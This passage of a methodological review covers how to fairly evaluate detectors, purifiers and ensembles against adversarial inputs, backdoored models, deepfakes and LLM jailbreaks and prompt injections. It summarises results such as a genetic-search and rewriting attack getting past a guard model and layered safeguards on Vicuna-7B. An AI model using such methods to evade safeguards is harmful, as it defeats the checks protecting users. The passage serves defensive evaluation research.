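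Mondal and colleagues also compare their method with tuning on the data supplied by OpenOOD, a standard benchmark. Detectors lost at most 3.4 points without the supplied data, and in several cases they improved. On ImageNet, the supplied data seems to have an advantage because it shares a source with some of the test data. OpenOOD takes it from OpenImage-O, a collection of photographs that is also one of the three test datasets in the "far" group. On that group, the supplied data gave the better result for all five detectors on both ImageNet benchmarks. On the "near" group, which doesn't contain OpenImage-O, tuning on removed classes was better in eight of ten cases, though sometimes by only a few hundredths of a point. The CIFAR results show no such pattern.

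According to the paper's text, the new method has the best PLF score on all five test datasets for ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50 network. In the table, it is best on only three, and noise does better on the other two.

### The same search for every defence

Removing classes from the training data lets the designer make tuning examples instead of collecting them. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, apply the same idea to attacks and extend it to every defence in the comparison. They study data poisoning, in which an attacker adds altered pictures to a classifier's training data. The trained model assigns any picture containing a secret pattern, the trigger, to a class the attacker chose, and works normally on other pictures. The defences try to repair a poisoned model with a small set of trusted pictures.

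A defender does not know the real attacker's trigger and so can't measure directly whether a repair has worked. Lukas and Kerschbaum therefore have the defender poison a model with BadNets, a simple attack that stamps a small patch on the picture. The defender knows this trigger and can measure the attack's success rate before and after each repair. For every defence, they run a grid search and keep the settings that give the lowest success rate while reducing accuracy on clean pictures by at most 2 percentage points. They search separately for each dataset, network and amount of trusted data, then use the same settings against all attacks.

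The table shows the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 when the defender has trusted pictures equal to 1% of the training set, or 500.

| Attack | No repair | New defence | Weight decay | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, used for tuning | 100% | 3% | 13% | 13% |
| A-Blend | 94% | 0% | 45% | 72% |
| A-Patch | 100% | 0% | 12% | 53% |
| Adv | 98% | 1% | 64% | 95% |
| Refool | 38% | 3% | 6% | 26% |
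| WaNet | 29% | 4% | 14% | 28% |

Weight decay, a standard way to keep a network's parameters small during further training, beat the older specialised defences after the same search. On ImageNet with 1% trusted data, it beat the new defence on two of the six attacks and matched it on two more. Because the search was equal, a lack of tuning can't explain a weak result for a simple method.

Even when all defences have equal access to the tuning attacks, those attacks can be more informative about some defences than others. On BadNets, weight decay and Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, are tied at 13%. On the Adv attack, weight decay stops about a third of what would have succeeded, while Neural Cleanse stops almost nothing. A table with only BadNets would have hidden this difference. Each figure comes from a single run, and Lukas and Kerschbaum chose the range of settings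 for every defence, including their own.

The equal search also turns the fixed-parameter defence into a tuned one, because it chooses the defence's parameters anew for each dataset and network. The comparison then measures how well the defence can do after tuning, which is useful to someone willing to tune it but not to someone who wants to install it with its published constants.

### Matching defences on benign cost

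The accuracy limit in that search controls a second source of unfairness. Almost any defence can stop more attacks if it is allowed to damage more harmless inputs, so two defences that differ in this damage are hard to compare. Lukas and Kerschbaum set a common upper limit on accuracy loss, but a defence that loses 0.5 points and one that loses 2 both pass. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) match the damage more closely in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*.

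The AI agent being tested looks at a picture of a web shop with five products and picks the one a customer asked for. The attacker visibly alters the photo of a wrong product, while keeping it recognisable, to make the agent pick it. Most of the defences are diffusion purifiers, which add random noise to the page to mask the attacker's changes and then remove the noise with a generative model. More noise removes more of the attack but also more of the detail the agent needs.

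For each purifier, Lin and colleagues search a grid of settings for a simpler defence and choose the one that loses the most clean accuracy without losing more than the purifier does. The simpler defence is therefore at least as accurate as the purifier on the clean pages used for matching, and is as strong as that limit allows. The purifier DC-4 lowers clean accuracy by 3.0 points and keeps 87.5% accuracy under attack. The strongest JPEG compression keeps 68.3%, but lowers clean accuracy by 7.5 points. At a matched loss of 3.0 points, JPEG keeps only 40.0%, so the gap grows from 19 to 47.5 points.

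Lin and colleagues use the same procedure to test whether a purifier benefits from adapting to each input. SSNI estimates how much noise each part of the page needs. The baseline adds the same amount everywhere, set at 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives the same clean accuracy as SSNI. DiffCAP measures how much the picture's internal representation still changes to determine when to stop adding noise. Its stopping threshold is either fixed at 0.96 or calibrated on pairs of clean and attacked pages. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets.

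| Defence | Accuracy on 200 clean pages | Accuracy on 60 attacked pages |
|---|---|---|
| Constant noise, level 0.175 | 90.5% (86.0–94.5) | 75.0% (63.3–85.0) |
| SSNI, level estimated from the input | 90.5% (86.0–94.5) | 56.7% (43.3–68.3) |
| Constant noise, level 0.048 | 91.5% (87.5–95.0) | 33.3% (21.7–45.0) |
| DiffCAP, threshold 0.96 | 91.5% (87.5–95.0) | 28.3% (16.7–40.0) |
| DiffCAP, calibrated threshold | 91.75% (87.75–95.25) | 29.2% (18.3–40.8) |

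The constant level beats SSNI by 18.3 points. The two defences' intervals for attacked pages overlap, but Lin and colleagues tested both on the same 60 pages, so they could compare the results page by page. This removes the variation caused by differences in difficulty between pages, and gives an interval of 8.3 to 30.0 points for the difference. On 273 attacked pages with new product classes, the difference was 17.9 points, with a narrower interval of 12.8 to 23.4. The second result matters more because nobody had used those pages to choose the level.

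SSNI lost because its noise estimate barely reacted to the attack. When the attacker made smooth, large-scale changes to the photo, the estimate rose only about 1% above its value on the clean photo. SSNI averaged a noise level of 0.048 on the attacked pages, and a constant level of 0.048 scored 23 points lower, so matching on average noise would have made SSNI the winner. Matching on accuracy lost on benign inputs is better, because users care about that loss and not about the amount of noise.

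Calibrating DiffCAP on attacked pages gained less than one point, well within the margin of error. A version of DiffCAP that examines the page in tiles reached 30.0% after calibration and lost 1 point on benign pages. Constant noise at level 0.1 also lost 1 point on benign pages but kept 51.7%. DiffCAP's main problem was therefore not a badly chosen threshold, and tuning could not fix it.

The defences can be matched only as precisely as their loss of benign performance can be measured, and on 200 pages, a single page is half a point. JPEG at quality 90 appeared to lower benign performance slightly more than the much harsher quality 60, which can only be chance. Added noise with a standard deviation of 16 missed the limit for DC-4 by 0.4 points, and the weaker setting that replaced it kept 30.0% under attack instead of 39.6%. Neither difference is large enough to remove DC-4's lead, but the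 rounding could change which defence ranks first when results are closer.

### Matching a detector to a filter

All the defences in that study change the picture and pass it on, so one measure of accuracy fits them all. A detector rejects inputs instead, and a filter gives no score on which to set a threshold. The two can still have equal benign costs if the tester counts correct answers that reach the user. On a clean input x with true class y, a filter T delivers a correct answer when f(T(x)) = y. A detector does so when it accepts the input and the classifier is right, that is, when s(x) ≤ τ and f(x) = y. The filter's rate is fixed, but the detector's threshold can move, so the tester chooses τ to satisfy

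P(s(x) ≤ τ and f(x) = y) = P(f(T(x)) = y).

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 clean pictures correctly, and 983 of them are still correct after filtering. The tester sets τ so that the detector flags 17 of the 1,000, then runs both defences on the same 100 attacks, each of which fools the unprotected classifier. If the filter restores 85 labels, the user gets 15 wrong answers. If the detector flags 90 attacks, the user gets 10 wrong answers but no correct ones. The detector is better where a wrong answer is dangerous and a refusal does little harm, but a user who needs an answer is better served by the filter. The comparison therefore needs to report the numbers of both correct and wrong answers.

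This calculation treats a false alarm and a wrong label on a clean picture as equally bad. If a wrong label is twice as bad for the user, the detector is allowed to flag 34 clean pictures instead of 17.

A random filter's effect on benign performance depends on how many runs the user combines and by what rule. On photographs containing text, DC-4 lowered performance by 10.8 points when Lin and colleagues averaged the scores of four runs and by 4.0 points when they took the most common answer from twenty. The tester has to fix the number of runs and the combining rule before setting the detector's threshold.

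The 2018 table that compares pixel deflection with feature squeezing does not match the two defences on how much they reduce performance on benign inputs. Feature squeezing reduced it almost five times as much as pixel deflection did. To match pixel deflection, the feature-squeezing detector would need a higher threshold, at which it would catch the same number of attacks or fewer. The published figures give detection at only one operating point, so the detector's rate at the higher threshold can't be worked out from them.

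### How Pixel Deflection got its single setting

Prakash and colleagues use one setting against every attack: 100 swapped pixels, replacements from within 10 pixels, and a denoising coefficient of 0.04. They found this setting through a search on 300 separate images, in which they looked at how well each value worked against each attack.

Their results show how much depended on the search. The columns give accuracy under three of the six attacks.

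| Swapped pixels | Clean pictures | FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.4% | 75.7% | 83.7% | 89.4% |
| 100 | 98.1% | 79.7% | 87.7% | 93.1% |
| 1,000 | 94.7% | 71.7% | 81.0% | 86.8% |
| 10,000 | 80.3% | 69.1% | 77.0% | 69.7% |

A hundred swaps was the best of these four values for all six attacks, so choosing a value separately for each attack would have gained nothing. The distance to the replacement pixel mattered less. Increasing it from 10 to 100 lowered accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack by about four points.

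Besides the three constants, Prakash and colleagues also had results on attacks for five denoising methods, two ways of sampling pixels from the neighbourhood and four ways of setting the new value. Replacing a pixel with a random neighbour gave 87.5% accuracy, averaged over the six attacks, and replacing it with the darkest neighbour gave 64.4%.

Xu and colleagues also picked one ensemble for all their attacks, so each column of the 2018 table shows a single configuration whose designers knew the attack methods when they chose it. The untuned filter and the tuned detector therefore differ less in tuning than their names suggest.

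### How the attack set affects the ranking

A fixed set of attacks makes a comparison precise because every defence receives identical inputs. Lin and colleagues could establish an 18-point advantage with only 60 pages because each page served as its own control. The result also held on 273 additional pages with new pictures, but those pages used the same attack methods. Testing whether a tuned advantage survives an unfamiliar attack family requires withholding whole families from tuning.

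Even a small change to the set of attacks can alter the result. For one test on photographs with text, Lin and colleagues had prepared an attack to survive JPEG compression at qualities from 60 to 95. With this attack in the set, compression at quality 20 kept 66.9% accuracy and quality 50 kept 47.9%. They then added an attack prepared for qualities from 10 to 95. Accuracy fell to 57.1% at quality 20 and 47.1% at quality 50, which cut the gap from 19 points to 10. Quality 20 had looked better before because it lay outside the range that the earlier attack covered. Nobody had designed the new attack against a particular defence.

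The comparison also depends on the strength of the attack. SSNI is designed for changes too small to see, and on 126 photographs with such changes it kept 84.7% accuracy, close to DC-4's 87.6%. Against the visible changes on the shop pages, the same two purifiers were about 30 points apart. Reported alone, each test would support a different conclusion about whether estimating the noise level is worthwhile.

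Some differences between detectors come from flaws in the test images. Techapanurak and colleagues noticed that the cropped TinyImageNet images commonly used in OOD tests had a two-pixel black border. With Wide ResNet and CIFAR-100, their detector scored 96.8 on these images and the Mahalanobis detector scored 92.6. On versions without the border, the Mahalanobis detector scored higher, 96.5 to 95.9, although both tests used the same tuning rule and the same source of photographs.

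## Studies of detector ensembles

An ensemble has more to tune than a single detector. Besides setting each member's threshold, the designer chooses which detectors to include and how to combine their outputs. Attack data can influence any of these choices.

### Choosing members and combining them

The simplest ways of combining detectors have no parameters. A majority vote flags an input if more than half of the detectors do, and a veto rule flags it if any detector does. A designer can choose either rule before seeing an attack. A weighted rule multiplies each detector's score by a number, which the designer normally fits to labelled examples. Stacking trains a second model on the detectors' outputs.

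Greedy addition is a common way to choose the detectors in an ensemble. The designer starts with the best detector, repeatedly adds the one that most improves the result on the tuning attacks, and stops when no addition helps. For ten candidates this takes at most 55 trials, far fewer than searching every subset, but each trial reuses the attack results. Another method is to cluster detectors with similar outputs and take one from each cluster, which avoids near-duplicates.

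Even a combination rule with one free parameter can be tuned badly. Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, describe a pair of deepfake detectors that they entered in a competition. Their rule called an image fake if either detector gave it a probability above 0.5, or if both gave it a probability above a second, lower threshold. On a sample of 5,000 fake and 2,000 real images, a second threshold of 0.04 added 825 correct alarms and 392 false ones. They chose 0.04 because it gave the largest surplus of correct alarms over false ones among the values they compared. But it flagged another 16.5% of the fakes and 19.6% of the real images, whereas a threshold of 0.06 would have added 11.6% and 8.7%. The surplus was larger at 0.04 only because the sample had more fakes than real images. In the competition, the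 pair correctly labelled only 43% and 57% of two sets of real images.

### The TrojAI procedure

TrojAI was a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, to find trojans in AI models. Trojans, also called backdoors, are behaviours activated by a trigger, like those that Lukas and Kerschbaum's defences try to remove. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes in detail how its testers built ensembles of detectors. Each detector examined a whole trained model and gave the probability that it had a trojan, so each test item was a model rather than a picture or a prompt. The same selection procedure would work for detectors of adversarial inputs.

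Each round had separate Train, Test and Holdout models. Teams developed their detectors on the Train models, and a leaderboard showed their overall scores on the Test models. They had no access to the Holdout models. The measure was cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer. A perfect detector scores 0, and one that always answers 50% scores 0.693.

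For round 3, whose models classified traffic signs, the testers started with 17 detectors from three teams, all with a loss below 0.44 on the Test models. They combined detectors with a random forest, which averages many decision trees that each learn from a random resample of the data. They then reduced the number of detectors as follows:

1. They measured how differently each pair of detectors ranked the Test models, using one minus Kendall's τ_b, a rank correlation that allows ties. If one detector gives four models 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.7, the rankings match and the distance is 0.
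2. They clustered the detectors by repeatedly merging the two groups with the closest pair of members. For an ensemble of a given size, they stopped at that number of groups and took the detector with the lowest loss from each.
3. They trained 100 forests for each size from 2 to 10 and measured accuracy on the models that each tree had not seen. Accuracy levelled off at seven or eight detectors, and they chose seven by looking at the plot.
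4. They shuffled each detector's outputs to see how much accuracy the forest lost, and removed the detectors that mattered least, one at a time. This took out three and left four, with at least one from each team.

Where necessary, they then adjusted the balance of the ensemble, and only afterwards tested it on the Holdout models.

Only the distances in step 1 are computed without the labels showing which models had trojans. The labels determine the initial cut at 0.44, the choice within each cluster, the size and the removals. The teams had also been using leaderboard scores from the same Test models to improve their detectors. A good Test result for the finished ensemble is therefore weak evidence, and the Holdout result matters much more.

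The report compares two stacked ensembles with single detectors over nine rounds. One ensemble uses LASSO regression, which penalises large weights and drops some members by setting their weights to zero. The other uses a support vector machine and keeps every member. The table lists the ensemble and the single detector with the lowest loss on the Test models, and the Holdout columns show how the same two did on new models.

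| Round and task | Ensemble, Test | Ensemble, Holdout | Single detector, Test | Single detector, Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, images | 0.189 | 0.258 | 0.303 | 0.281 |
| 2, images | 0.266 | 0.414 | 0.324 | 0.389 |
| 3, images | 0.165 | 0.171 | 0.299 | at least 0.310 |
| 4, images | 0.156 | 0.259 | 0.322 | 0.323 |
| 5, sentiment of reviews | 0.087 | 0.179 | 0.252 | 0.241 |
| 6, sentiment of reviews | 0.166 | 0.343 | 0.255 | 0.296 |
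| 7, names in text | 0.180 | 0.188 | 0.297 | 0.322 |
| 8, question answering | 0.253 | 0.483 | 0.307 | 0.436 |
| 9, three language tasks | 0.304 | 0.605 | 0.326 | 0.391 |

The ensemble wins all nine rounds on the Test models but only five on the Holdout models. Its average lead falls from 0.10 to about 0.01, if the single detector's score in round 3 is taken as 0.310. The results differ widely between rounds. In rounds 3 and 7, the ensemble did almost as well on the Holdout models as on the Test models, and far better than the single detector. In round 9, its loss doubled. The LASSO ensemble for round 2, which nearly matched the other ensemble on the Test models, scored 0.716 on the Holdout models, worse than answering 50% every time.

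Reese and colleagues suspect overfitting, made worse by the similarity of the detectors. The average correlation between two detectors' outputs ranged from 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the round and the set of models. They conclude that the best individual detectors are currently more reliable. They also write that both ensembles beat the individual detectors on the Holdout models in round 6, but the ensembles are third and fourth in their table.

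### When the size decides the ranking

The number of members can determine whether an ensemble beats a single detector. *Combinatorial Lock for Trojan-Resilient AI Engines via Hash-Assisted Spectral Filtering* (Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for image classifiers that contain several backdoors, designed to run directly on AI hardware. It passes a compressed description of the classifier's internal activations to several anomaly detectors, called experts, and flags the image if a weighted sum of their scores reaches a threshold. The weights and threshold come from a validation set. The table shows the AUROC for different numbers of experts.

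| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 expert | 0.8957 |
| 2 experts | 0.9184 |
| 4 experts | 0.9715 |
| 5 experts | 0.9800 |
| 6 experts | 0.9854 |
| 7 experts | 0.9711 |
| 9 experts | 0.9204 |
| 10 experts | 0.8872 |
| 12 experts | 0.8403 |
| Simple rule on the size of the activations | 0.9376 |
| Single Mahalanobis distance | 0.9666 |

The ensemble beats the Mahalanobis distance only with four to seven experts. The nine sizes average 0.930, below even the simple rule, so a designer who picked one of them at random would on average have done better without an ensemble. Chatterjee and colleagues explain that a single expert is too coarse, while too many split the signal into parts that are mostly noise.

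The scores rise and fall smoothly around the peak at six experts, which suggests that the peak is not due to chance alone. But the paper gives no margin of error and does not identify the data used for the sweep. If the number of experts was chosen on the same images used to compute the AUROC, some of the winning margin of 0.019 could be selection bias.

The gain also depends heavily on the baseline. The six-expert ensemble gains 0.090 over the one-expert version, almost five times its gain over Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance is one of the six detectors in the ensemble, so the one-expert version is not the best single detector available.

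Chatterjee and colleagues describe their defence as training-free and requiring no knowledge of the trigger, but they chose its operating point by measuring how often attacks succeeded at different settings. They leave unseen triggers to future work.

### Detectors that miss the same attacks

Combining detectors helps to the extent that they miss different attacks. Suppose two detectors see the same inputs, and an attack succeeds only if it gets past both. If the first lets through a share p₁ of attacks and the second a share p₂, the share that passes both is

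p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use this identity to explain when layers of defence pay off. The first term is the share that would pass if the failures were independent. The second is their covariance, which equals ρ times the two standard deviations, and a yes-or-no event with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)).

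If the first detector misses 20% of attacks and the second misses 10%, the square root is √(0.16 × 0.09) = 0.12. With ρ = 0, the pair misses 0.02 + 0 = 2% of attacks. With ρ = 0.5, it misses 0.02 + 0.06 = 8%. Adding the first detector to the second therefore lowers the miss rate by eight percentage points when their misses are independent, but by only two when ρ = 0.5. The correlation can't exceed ⅔ here, because the pair can't miss more attacks than the second detector does alone.

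Correlation between detectors has the opposite effect on false alarms, so the ideal members would miss different attacks but raise false alarms on the same inputs. If two detectors each flag 1% of harmless inputs and either can reject an input, the pair rejects 1.99% of harmless inputs when their false alarms are independent, but only 1% when they flag exactly the same ones.

### Seven safeguards around a language model

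Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards for Vicuna-7B, an openly available chatbot with weak safety training. Two have constant settings. One is a system prompt that encourages refusals. The other, a perturbation aggregator, changes 10% of the characters in each of four copies of the user's prompt and returns a response from the majority. The third safeguard is a guard model, a separate language model that classifies prompts and responses as safe or unsafe and has no adjustable threshold. The other four are a filter for improbable text, a statistic for unusual tokens, and two probes that read the chatbot's internal activations at different depths. Their thresholds block about 1% of a separate set of 805 ordinary instructions.

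The main attack was a genetic search that recombined fluent sentences around each of 100 harmful requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran it three times against each safeguard and against the unprotected chatbot, and measured three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- **Shared vulnerability to a request.** This is the correlation between two safeguards' failures when the attacker writes a different prompt for each safeguard but wants the same harmful content.
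- **Shared failure on a prompt.** This is the correlation when both safeguards receive the identical prompt, and it is the ρ in the identity.
- **Success against the whole stack.** This is the share of requests for which an attacker gets past all the safeguards together.

For the 15 pairs without the guard model, shared vulnerability to a request ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same attack on the unprotected chatbot agreed at an average of 0.620, mainly because some requests are easier to get answered than others, so these figures do not establish common weaknesses. Accounting for how readily the unprotected chatbot answered each request removed 71% of the average correlation. Five pairs were above 0.620, but by at most 0.026, while the three estimates behind that average spanned 0.094. No pair was distinguishably above the agreement that occurs without any safeguard, so a designer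 could not have used these figures to decide which safeguards to combine.

Comparing which prompts the safeguards failed on was even more misleading. On 800 attack prompts, the failures of the text filter and one of the probes had a correlation of exactly 1, because neither blocked any prompt and so both "failed" whenever the unprotected chatbot did. Four of the seven safeguards let the chatbot's own answer through on at least 770 of the 800 prompts.

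The results for the whole stack show the benefits and drawbacks of the extra layers. The right-hand column is the share of 100 harmless prompts that went unanswered.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Perturbation aggregator alone | 65% | 20% |
| Six safeguards, without the guard model | 57% | 82% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
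| All seven safeguards | 2% | 83% |

Adding the other six safeguards to the guard model made no detectable difference to attack success and more than tripled the refusals. Without the guard model, the six together did better than the best of them, the perturbation aggregator, but by less than the separate tests had suggested. In those tests, 47% of the attempts defeated all six safeguards individually, while 57% succeeded against the six together. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

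The separate tests also underestimated refusals. For 60% of the harmless prompts, at least one of the seven safeguards refused when tested alone, but the assembled stack refused 83%. If the safeguards had refused prompts independently of one another, the combined rate would have been 81%. Their tendency to refuse the same prompts should have lowered that rate by about 21 points, but the reduction disappeared because some layers change the text that later layers receive. The stack refused 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused by itself.

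The guard model's strength depended on the attack. It let through 3% of attempts in the first attack but 19% in a second, in which another language model read the chatbot's replies and rewrote the harmful request. The guard model did worse even though the second attacker tried a median of only 24 prompts per request, compared with 720 in the first attack. All the other safeguards let through fewer attempts than before. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, the guard model recognised the sentences used in the first attack as a jailbreak, but the rewritten requests looked harmless. Someone who selected ensemble members by their results on the first attack would therefore have picked the guard model, the only safeguard that did worse on the second.

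A repeat on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses harmful requests more readily, gave a similar result for the six-layer stack. Based on the separate tests, 1.3% of attacks should have succeeded, but 6.3% did. The best single safeguard let through 5.3%.

### A perfect pilot that failed at deployment

Besides their competition entry, Kim and colleagues tried to recognise deepfakes altered to fool detectors. One of their detectors was an ensemble of Mahalanobis distances at five depths of a vision model. They built it on 100 images from each of four categories: real, unaltered fake, compressed real and adversarially altered. It separated the adversarially altered images from the other three categories with an AUROC of 1.000.

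Two of the five depths also scored 1.000 on every comparison by themselves, so the pilot was too easy to show any benefit from combining depths.

Kim and colleagues then tested the ensemble on the competition's 24,404 test images. It flagged none of them as altered, and also missed all 1,002 altered images the team had submitted. Before this test, they had used all the available data to recalculate the statistics that define a normal image, but had kept the decision boundary from the pilot. The new data were more varied, and the average distance rose from 224 to 1,514, so the old boundary was no longer appropriate. The cross-validated AUROC was still 1.000. Five attempted fixes caught at most 4.4% of the team's altered images.

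This failure is of the updated detector and not necessarily of the one in the pilot, because the paper reports no test that kept the original statistics. It still illustrates a weakness of tuned ensembles, whose weights and boundary fit one scale of member scores. An update to the reference data can invalidate them even if the attack stays the same.

An earlier ensemble by the same team failed for a different reason. It cropped each image in three ways and recorded how the outputs of eight detectors changed. The best single change had an AUROC of 0.761, and a random forest on all 24 changes reached 0.981. On the competition images, however, ordinary compression changed the detectors' outputs in almost the same way as an attack. The forest's false-positive rate was 87% for images with an estimated JPEG quality below 50 and 7% for those at 90 or above.

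The team had more success with a simple signal that needs no fitted weights. They applied a small median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and measured how much one deepfake detector's output changed. On uncompressed images from four sources, the AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.98. The result still involved some tuning, since the detector was the best of six they tried. The signal disappeared at JPEG quality 70 and below.

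They then combined this signal with three other filter responses by logistic regression, which allows a direct comparison between one constant filter and a fitted ensemble. The ensemble gained at most 0.02 on uncompressed images and between 0.04 and 0.09 at JPEG quality 80, so fitting the weights helped most where the single filter had weakened.

### One fixed defence or an equally large ensemble

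Anyone choosing a defence to install needs to compare the ensemble with the best single defence, including how often each refuses benign requests. Whether an ensemble's results come from tuning or from its number of members doesn't affect that choice. The guard model alone stopped about as many of the genetic search's attacks as all seven safeguards together, and its refusal rate on benign requests was 57 points lower.

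To show that tuning improved an ensemble, a researcher needs to compare it with an untuned ensemble of the same size, because adding members can help without any tuning. Reese and colleagues cite Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that if independent voters are each right more than half the time, the probability that their majority is right approaches 1 as their number grows. Three independent detectors that are each right 80% of the time give a correct majority in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of cases. If a tuned ensemble of three is right 91% of the time, it is 11 points better than one member but only 1.4 points better than the untuned vote. Real detectors are correlated, so the untuned vote usually gains less, and the tester has to measure how much.

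A tester can build this baseline by drawing members at random from the same candidates, giving them equal weights and fixing the voting rule in advance. Repeating the draw shows how much the result depends on which members are chosen. Chatterjee and colleagues report no equally weighted ensemble of six, so their results don't show how much of the gain comes from the fitted weights and how much from the number of experts. For a random filter such as pixel deflection, the natural counterpart is a vote over as many runs as the ensemble has members.

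Random draws are less informative when one candidate dominates. A random three of Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards would include the guard model 3 times in 7, and the average would mostly reflect how often it was drawn. The strongest member alone is then the more demanding baseline, provided that the tester identifies it using different attacks from those in the final comparison.

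## Experiments that withhold whole attack families from tuning

A tuned detector that wins on familiar attacks may have learned those attacks and little else. A tester can check this by keeping an entire attack family away from the designer, and repeating the experiment for each family in turn:

1. The tester sets one family aside.
2. The designer makes every choice that depends on attacks, such as thresholds, features and ensemble members, using only the other families and some harmless inputs.
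3. The tester runs the finished detector on the missing family and on fresh harmless inputs.
4. Both repeat these steps until every family has been the missing one.

This leave-one-family-out test gives one result per family, each from a slightly different version of the detector. A fixed-parameter defence isn't retuned for each withheld family, so the tester can run it once on every family and compare it with the detector family by family. But the six attacks on pixel deflection would not count as withheld, because Prakash and colleagues used all of them to choose its constants.

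Testers can also withhold single prompts or whole datasets, and each choice supports a different claim.

| What the tester withholds | What tuning and test data may still share | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts or pictures | Attack methods, sources, formatting | The detector works on more examples of the same mixture |
| An attack family | Source of the harmless inputs, list of harmful requests, closely related methods | The detector works on a method it was not tuned on |
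| A dataset | Attack methods that several datasets contain | The detector works on material that someone else collected |

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. Just under half are malicious, including jailbreaks, plain harmful requests, attempts to extract a password, and instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs. Fomin trained a logistic regression to recognise malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations and tested it in two ways. Cross-validation splits all the prompts at random into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. The leave-one-dataset-out test withholds a complete dataset from training each time. The table gives the AUROC for four language models.

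| Language model | Cross-validation | One dataset left out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 0.080 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 0.084 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 0.154 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 0.165 |

Cross-validation makes the four classifiers look equally good, although they differ by up to nine points on unfamiliar datasets. The official test sets for six of the datasets didn't reveal this difference either. Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.997 on them because their prompts came from the same sources as the training data.

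The lower figures have two weaknesses, which work in opposite directions. The first is that, for every model except Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin chose which layer to read by average accuracy on the left-out datasets, so those datasets influenced the detector. This choice can matter, since average accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 71.6% to 82.3% over seven combinations of layer and position. The second weakness is that the AUROC pools scores from 17 separately trained classifiers (Fomin merged two of the datasets), and their scales differ. The best threshold was 0.01 for some datasets and 0.73 for another. A classifier can therefore rank the prompts within its own dataset well and still lower the pooled figure. Part of the loss comes from calibration, though it still affects anyone who has to use a single threshold.

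The averages also hide large differences between datasets. With Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier caught 90.8% of AdvBench and only 42.8% of HarmBench, although both consist of harmful requests. It caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, which contains instructions hidden in the output of software tools, but the same method applied to Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of it.

### Shortcuts and related datasets

Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a classifier can label these prompts correctly by recognising which dataset they came from, without learning to detect attacks. Fomin trained a second classifier on the same activations to identify the source dataset, and it was right 89% of the time.

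It is less clear how much of the gap these shortcuts cause. Fomin identified 14 features whose usefulness depended on particular datasets, but removing them changed the average AUROC by only 0.1 points. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset lowered average accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The directions that identify the dataset therefore seem to carry some information about attacks too. The single-class datasets don't fully explain the gap either, because it was 12.5 points in accuracy on five datasets that mix both kinds of prompt. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none of them closed the gap.

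A left-out dataset may also have a close relative in the training data. Fomin tested this by withholding whole categories of attack.

| Category | Accuracy, one dataset left out | Accuracy, whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |

AdvBench and HarmBench prompts produce similar activations, so tuning on one helps the classifier detect the other, and accuracy falls sharply when both are withheld. Related data can also reduce accuracy. On LLMail, a set of malicious emails used for indirect injection, accuracy was 9.9 points higher when all three indirect injection datasets were withheld than when only LLMail was.

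### A simpler classifier on the same left-out datasets

Fomin also tried a classifier that learns no weights. It averages the activations of malicious and harmless training prompts separately, then assigns a new prompt to whichever average is closer in Mahalanobis distance. This is still a tuned detector because the averages come from labelled attacks, although Fomin describes it as training-free and it leaves the designer much less to choose. Its accuracy on left-out datasets, weighted by dataset size, was 76.0%, compared with 81.8% for logistic regression.

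The two classifiers had different false-positive rates in this comparison. At their default thresholds, logistic regression flagged 6.8% of the prompts in the purely harmless datasets, and the simpler classifier about 3.1%. Fomin also reports how many attacks logistic regression catches when its threshold is set to flag 3.0% of those prompts, which allows a fairer comparison. The right-hand column comes from the simpler classifier's accuracy on each dataset, so it is approximate where a dataset includes a few harmless prompts.

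| Attack | Logistic regression, FPR 3.0% | Distance to averages, FPR 3.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Password extraction | 54% | 84% |
| Instructions in tool outputs | 88% | 100% |
| Jailbreaks | 56% | 65% |
| Harmful requests | 64% | 70% |
| Instructions in emails, code and tables | 60% | 33% |

When the two classifiers wrongly flag nearly the same share of benign prompts, the simpler one does better on four of the five kinds of attack. Logistic regression is more accurate overall largely because of the last row, which covers almost a quarter of all the prompts. Its fitted weights are the better choice for someone who mainly expects malicious emails, but they gave no general advantage on unfamiliar datasets.

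### Counting a single miss as a failure

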